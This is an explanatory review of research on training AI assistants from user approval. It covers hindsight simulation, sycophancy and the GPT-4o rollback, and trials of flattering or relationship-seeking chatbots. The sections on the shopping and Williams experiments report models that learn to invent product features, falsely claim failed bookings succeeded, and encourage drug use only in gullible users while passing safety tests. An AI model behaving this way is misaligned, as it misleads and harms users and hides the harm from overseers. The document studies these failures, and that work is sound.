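A user who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a theory and an experiment around this problem. They separate two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $w$ stand for the relevant facts about the world, such as whether a television has the feature a buyer needs. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(w,z)$ the value of what the user then does and experiences. The *foresight value* is

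$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(z)}\,[U(w,z)],$$

where $b(z)$ is what the user believes about the facts. The *hindsight value* is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\,[U(w,z)],$$

where $P$ is a forecast of the facts that does not depend on what the assistant told the user. The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the user does. Only in the foresight value does it also affect how well the user thinks things will go.

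Suppose a buyer gains 1 unit from a television that has the required feature, loses 1 unit from one that lacks it, and gets 0 from buying nothing. If the buyer believes the television has the feature with probability $q$, buying it seems worth $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. Now suppose the true probability is 0.2.

| What the assistant does | Buyer's belief | Buyer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
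|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the odds accurately | 0.2 | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates | 0.9 | Buys | +0.8 | −0.6 |

An assistant is rewarded for exaggerating when ratings follow the foresight value, and for accuracy when they follow the hindsight value. In the earlier model of an assistant, approval was a fixed amount that bad advice did not reduce. Here, the assistant can also increase approval by changing the user's beliefs. Training on foresight value therefore creates an *influence incentive*, a reason for a system to change what users want or believe to improve its score.

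Ratings based on immediate approval also reward good news that is true. The problem arises when the user can't tell whether the news is true, for example when only the assistant can see the product details.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A second model, which they call a world model, predicts what will happen after the user acts, and the evaluator sees the prediction before giving a rating. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to exaggerate, because nothing the assistant says to the user can change the simulation's errors.

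But errors in the world model can still lead to bad advice. If the model estimated the probability in the example at 0.4, buying would have a hindsight value of −0.2 and training would still favour the accurate answer. If it estimated 0.6, the value would be +0.2 and training would favour the exaggeration.

The theory also says how far ahead the evaluator needs to look. Liang and colleagues proved that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the difference in value between two ways of assisting is off by at most

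$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and results differ by at most one unit, the error is at most 9 units with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. This limit shrinks because later steps count for less, so the guarantee would not apply for someone who thinks that harm in ten years matters as much as harm tomorrow.

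### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about three products of the same kind, such as televisions. The customer needs one feature, for instance 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features, though some entries are unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to rely on the chatbot.

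*True utility* measures how well the customer does. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

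Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service they preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training on each task. In the immediate-feedback version, the customer compared the shops before learning anything about the purchase. In the version with *partial hindsight*, the customer first learned whether the chosen product had the required feature. The researchers also tried *oracle hindsight*, which revealed everything about the products.

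As training on immediate feedback progressed, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with the most common reinforcement-learning method, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one.

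The transcripts show how the immediate-feedback models got their ratings. In one, an immediate-feedback model told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. By the utility measure, a customer who believes the false claim and buys the cheaper of those two televisions expects a utility of 1 but gets −1. A customer who hears the truth buys nothing and gets 0.

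Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each person had one shopping task with an invented requirement, asked about features and prices, and received answers the model had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

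| Training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback and the hindsight-trained chatbot received practically the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them by customer satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the better one. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot.

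Hindsight training worked only for the outcomes it revealed. One simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the products had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it and learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that the $770 one did too. The purchase had a true utility of 0.81, and the customer, with only partial hindsight, had no reason to complain.

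### How far the shopping result reaches

The experiment is good evidence that approval can reward false optimism, but it tested this under favourable conditions. The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, trained on a single task with feedback only from simulated customers. The researchers checked the simulated customer's choices against those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The simulated customer's choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and people choosing between imaginary shops may not behave like people spending their own money.

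Participants in the main study didn't spend their own money either. They received $1.10, typically finished in just under five minutes, and learned the outcome within that time. The study also compared the two trained chatbots only with each other, so the claim that immediate feedback made the chatbot worse than it was before training depends on the simulations.

The false claims were wrong when the chatbot made them, and anyone with the product table could have objected at once. This is therefore not delayed harm in the strict sense, where even a fully informed judge would have approved the decision. A developer could fix this fault by checking answers against the table. But the experiment does show why raters who lack the information reward wrong answers, and the same would apply when nobody has the information because the outcome lies in the future.

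Training on immediate feedback in the shop only slightly reduced the model's truthfulness on other tasks, while hindsight training seems to have improved it somewhat. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of tests for made-up facts fell from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate feedback and rose to 0.50 with hindsight. A measure of how much its answers shifted to suit users' stated preferences rose from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and fell to 0.667 with hindsight.

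### Learning which users to mislead

An earlier experiment showed that approval training could produce much worse behaviour if some users rewarded that behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. They let it talk to simulated users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

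In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly if it admitted it. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

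Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who would to 2%. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users appeared independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This result did not depend on explicitly describing a user as gullible.

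This happens because a model that recognizes the two groups can please both by encouraging only the 2%, whereas treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group. Treating the groups differently also makes the harm hard to find, because an evaluator who sampled 100 users at random would on average meet only two who got harmful advice from the model. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

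The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

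When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read that reasoning could mistake the advice for genuine concern, although written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Looking slightly further ahead did not prevent the harm. In a third setting, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and then reported back within the same conversation. The researchers had made these users enjoy the experience, so their later ratings rewarded the model for encouraging it, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. A longer horizon helps only if it includes the bad consequences. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations would make manipulation worse.

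Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users, and they acknowledge that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour or how strongly. It shows that a model can learn the behaviour even when very few users reward it, and that the average rating can look good while a minority of users get dangerous advice.

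### The GPT-4o update

The closest real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signal. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

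OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes, including the new feedback signal, more use of what the model remembered about each user, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if no single signal is very wrong. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.3 points higher on thumbs-up data. If thumbs-up data has 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10 points lower overall. The two answers tie at 40%, so a developer who gradually increased the weight of thumbs-up data would see the frank answer score higher until that point and the flattering one score higher after it.

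OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report how the same update would have behaved without the thumbs data, so its account does not show how much of the sycophancy that data caused. Users' saved memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. These measures also record immediate approval, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault that training on immediate approval had helped to cause. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. The good results don't prove that users liked the flattery itself, since the update changed other things too.

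In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published during the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help users who come to regret the advice they got more than it would help the people in Sharma and colleagues' data who adopted a false belief and remained happy with it.

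### What has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its checks before each release and give more weight to its expert testers' judgment. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if user trials went well. It planned to let some users try new models early and comment on them.

Its next major model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic in the company's own tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early live trials, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. These results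 show that developers can considerably reduce obvious flattery when they measure it.

Sycophancy remained common in some kinds of conversation in 2026. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The study found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sharma and colleagues also found the most disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships, where an assistant usually hears one side of the story and can't check it.

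Later in the year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A model that disagrees more often will sometimes do so without good reason, so a lower sycophancy score is not always an improvement for the user.

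Answers to personal questions also remained directive. When Cheng and colleagues gave recent models the same prompts, GPT-5.5 was the most likely to make a judgment or decision for the user. They also asked models to judge whether a user wanted a fast answer, durable learning or help working something out alone. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the fast answer for about half of the prompts or slightly more, while four small open models did so for at most 8%. Telling the models that the user wanted to work things out alone made their answers less directive, so their usual behaviour comes more from an assumption about users than from a lack of ability.

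It is hard to say how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from training on approval. Models first learn from human writing, in which people often agree with and flatter each other, and Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that the contribution of each training stage was unclear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier research that traced some of the behaviour to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines the question by measuring sycophancy at different stages of training, including before any training on preferences. Training models to be warm, a style that users like, can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to an April 2026 paper in *Nature* cited by *Pander Score* (2026).

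Scores from different sycophancy tests are not comparable, because researchers use the word for several kinds of behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and how often it protects the user's self-image too much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports that results can also change substantially when a user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against people's perceptions. It also cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

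None of the three measures would detect the practice that a student loses when an assistant completes a programming exercise.

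## Are people worse off after weeks with an assistant they like?

In randomized trials lasting up to four weeks, people who used a more likeable assistant did not end up measurably more depressed, anxious or lonely than people who used a less likeable one. In one three-week trial, though, they felt slightly worse about their social lives. Observational studies often link heavy chatbot use to loneliness, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots more.

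Researchers can test whether approval and welfare move in opposite directions by randomly assigning people to two assistants and checking whether the group with the better-liked one fares worse. A positive result would apply to the group as a whole, but it would not show that the people who rated the assistant highly were the ones it harmed, because an assistant could please half of its users and hurt the other half.

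### A single conversation about a conflict

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026 by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, first compared 11 models with people. The comparison used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the statements about potentially harmful acts.

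In the main result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

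Approval rose while willingness to repair the relationship fell. But the researchers measured intentions right after one conversation and did not check whether the relationships suffered. Refusing to apologize can also be the right decision, although in the imagined disputes most forum readers had blamed the person who would be apologizing.

The comparison also makes it hard to say which chatbot changed people's minds, because the other version disapproved of what the user had done. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. A later experiment by a partly overlapping team suggests that disapproval may explain some of the difference. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic one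 did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, so both results can be right.

### Three weeks of affirmation

The same team's main research was five studies with 3,075 people, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance. In the first study, 228 participants said they wanted much more understanding and reassurance from friends, partners and family than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical information from both.

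In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued. It scored no higher for information, so its advantage was in the kinds of support that people mainly seek from each other.

A third study examined what 592 people expected from their next conversation with someone they knew. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people thought it would take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

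The fourth study tested whether such effects last. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics were situations in which someone might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so sycophantic answers could easily do harm. All three versions used GPT-4o, which tends to affirm people even without instructions to do so. The researchers therefore had to edit the neutral version's answers with a second request to the model.

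People in the sycophantic group felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people in the neutral group. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations means that a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

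This is the best evidence so far that approval and a part of later welfare can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence of harm in general. People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and their emotional wellbeing did not differ. Three of the study's four main outcomes showed no significant effect: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, listed in advance, so the result needs repeating. The study also used a neutral AI as the comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied with no AI.

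The fourth main outcome did change. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that people became less satisfied because they compared others with the AI. People in the neutral group felt that others understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

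In the last study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which. The sycophantic version was the favourite of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who relied on such choices would pick the version that slightly lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial.

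### Does an AI adviser make people less willing to ask others?

A shorter trial offers weaker evidence in a similar direction. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, a second group's had access to earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

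With each session, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful. By the end, people in the first two groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice than at the start. People in the third group stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as they had been. They were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than people in the first group, while the difference for friends narrowly missed statistical significance.

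The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. Closeness alone can't explain the result, because all three groups felt about equally close to their chatbots.

Approval rose in this trial, while comfort with human advisers fell in two of the groups. But every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could have another cause, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The trial found no difference between the groups in participants' regret about what they had shared or confidence in their own abilities.

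### Liking and wanting over four weeks

An assistant's appeal can fade while people's attachment to it grows. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They drew on addiction research, which distinguishes *liking* an experience (the pleasure it gives) from *wanting* it (the desire for more). A gambler, for example, may keep playing while enjoying it less and less.

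The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme, it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed personal interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal. They did this by changing the model's internal calculations instead of giving it written instructions.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, to find another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector $v$ to the numbers $A$ in one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

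$$A' = A + \lambda v$$

In the trial, the researchers set the vector's strength $\lambda$ to one of five values from −1 to +1, with zero leaving the model's usual behavior unchanged. Using the vector gave them finer control than written instructions and kept the AI's style stable even if someone asked it to behave differently. But the vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so the trial tested a combination of the two.

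Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
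| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

In the first session, people found relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than formal AI. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking AI and warmed to the formal one. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would have overestimated the lasting difference nearly threefold.

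Wanting, measured by sadness when the conversations ended, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be an ordinary reaction to the end of a daily routine. The researchers let people take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, but the average rate was not significantly higher for relationship-seeking AI.

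Greater attachment need not be a problem if the relationship is good for someone, but in this trial it brought no measurable lasting benefit. Relationship-seeking AI put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this effect also faded. Emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was not measurably better or worse after four weeks with this AI than with the kind people liked less. The estimate was precise enough to make an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely.

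The comparison between topics came closer to showing that people can prefer conversations that leave them worse off. At first, people who discussed emotional matters with the AI liked it more than people who discussed politics, by about four points out of 100. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the politics group's.

This does not mean that the emotional conversations themselves were harmful. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and completed the same scales about a month later. People who had discussed emotional matters for four weeks were doing about as well as that group, while those who had discussed politics were doing somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more beneficial. They did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have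 differed in other ways.

### How many people wanted the AI more but liked it less?

Kirk and colleagues also examined individuals, which the other trials mostly did not. They sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of developing dependency. That percentage alone does not show that liking and wanting no longer moved together. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting usually changed in the same direction.

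The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. This suggests that an assistant's design can make the pattern more common. But the results concern two kinds of feeling towards the AI, and the researchers did not report that the 23% were worse off in the rest of their lives.

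### Acting on advice

An assistant can also affect people's lives through the decisions they make on its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

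By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies said they had followed them. People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Discussing personal matters did not improve people's wellbeing. Straight after the conversation, those who had done so scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies. Talking about hobbies had improved people's mood, which may account for much of this difference. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety.

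People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than those who did not. But the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies, and those who acted on advice may just have been more ready to make changes in their lives.

In this trial, neither approval nor later welfare changed much. Participants thought the personal advice had helped them about as much as the hobby group thought its advice had, and on average they were right. The trial provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful answers. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one.

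### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

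People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start. But the participants chose how much to use it. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for instance, might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

The results from the randomized part of the study are more favourable. People used the expressive voice the most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people with the same daily use, those with the expressive voice ended up 0.03 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale and 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot on a five-point scale. So the version people used most did not leave them worse off by these measures, although its advantages faded among the heaviest users.

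Even this comparison is harder to interpret than a simple random one, because the type of voice affected how long people used the chatbot. The effects of the topic were also small and mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than conversations on topics they chose.

Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month in all the groups. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

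Other studies have found similar correlations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing and links this to less interaction with other people. According to PsyPost, a 2026 study by Folk and Dunn in *Psychological Science* linked turning to chatbots for company with greater loneliness later. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The study also relied on self-reports and did not assign participants to use a chatbot.

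### Evidence that AI companions help

In some experiments, AI companions have made people less lonely. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than activities such as watching YouTube videos. An earlier version of the paper also describes a study in which a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

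In these experiments, the immediate experience and the outcome were both good. People also underestimated how much the companion had helped them. If that is common, ratings may sometimes understate how much an assistant helps users, whereas the argument against training on approval depends on ratings overstating it.

The relief may not last. Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, calls the paper the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that a two-week trial with 296 first-year university students found no lasting benefit from a chatbot. Li and colleagues randomly assigned the students to text another new student, chat with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or write one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal.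 Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. One group used Replika, which the researchers describe as the most popular companion chatbot in the United States, and the comparison group did another activity.

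These results are compatible if a companion chatbot eases loneliness for a few hours or days without changing how much human company a person has. They also suggest that the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. An hour with the chatbot may be better for a lonely person than an hour of videos, but worse than an hour spent getting to know a classmate.

### Comparing the trials

The table shows how approval and later outcomes changed in the main randomized comparisons. Most of the trials set how often people used the assistant and paid them to take part. These trials could therefore miss harm that arises when people like an assistant so much that they choose to spend many hours with it.

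| Trial | Length | Better-liked option | How its users fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | One conversation | Sycophantic AI | Less willing to repair a conflict than with a disapproving AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Sycophantic AI | Slightly less satisfied with social life than with a neutral AI, no difference in mood |
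| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Relationship-seeking AI | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, then two to three weeks | Neither, by perceived value of the advice | No lasting difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Expressive voice, by time spent | Slightly less lonely than text users with the same daily use |
| De Freitas and colleagues | From one session to a week | AI companion | Less lonely |

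### Who was affected most?

The trials had mixed results on whether some people are especially vulnerable to sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its effects were no stronger among people with fewer social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. In the *Science* experiments, sycophancy had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. In one of the three experiments, it also had more influence on how people with positive attitudes towards AI judged themselves. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

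Fang and colleagues found that people who form strong emotional attachments tended to end up lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted more social connection were more likely to see human qualities in the chatbot, and that those who did reported that the chatbot had a greater effect on their relationships. These are all correlations, because researchers can't assign these traits to people.

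In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed the assistant's advice more often. This would put them at greater risk if the advice were bad.

The most serious allegations concern people these trials were not designed to study. Families have sued developers after young users died, alleging that chatbots contributed to their deaths. Courts have to decide whether those claims are true. The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim, Luettgau and their colleagues recruited adults from the general population, and some added safeguards that ordinary users do not have.

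Trials of this size would also miss rare harms. Luettgau and colleagues report that about 800 million people were using GPT-4o at the time of their study. A serious harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 8,000 of them, but a trial with 2,000 participants would have about a 2% chance of including anyone affected.

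## Does help that people value weaken their own abilities?

Help that does a task for people can leave them less able to do it alone. Randomized experiments show this most clearly for learners who ask an AI for the answers, and the effect can appear within 15 minutes. Hints and explanations usually cause no such loss, and some AI tutors have improved learning. Whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have is less certain, because the studies of them were not randomized and reached different conclusions.

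### Why only an unaided test shows the loss

People build and keep skills through practice. When an assistant does the work for them, they miss that practice, so a beginner may never acquire the skill and an expert may gradually lose it. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared programming with and without AI. They said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through their code less often to see what it did, and did less to break problems into smaller parts. They also more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they found and fixed bugs about as often as they did without AI, so it had not replaced all their practice.

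A capable assistant can make up for a user's weaker skills, so the finished work may look as good as ever. The loss appears when the user has to work without the assistant, as in an exam, or has to notice the assistant's mistakes. Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to supervise AI well, and that relying on AI may weaken that expertise.

Researchers therefore measure *unaided performance*, which is how well someone does a task once the assistant is gone. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a demanding test of this. Novices had 90 minutes to build a web application for scheduling courses. The researchers then switched off any AI help, put a fault in the program and gave the novices 30 minutes to repair it by hand. The repair required code that their working versions had already contained,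 so the test showed whether they understood what they had built.

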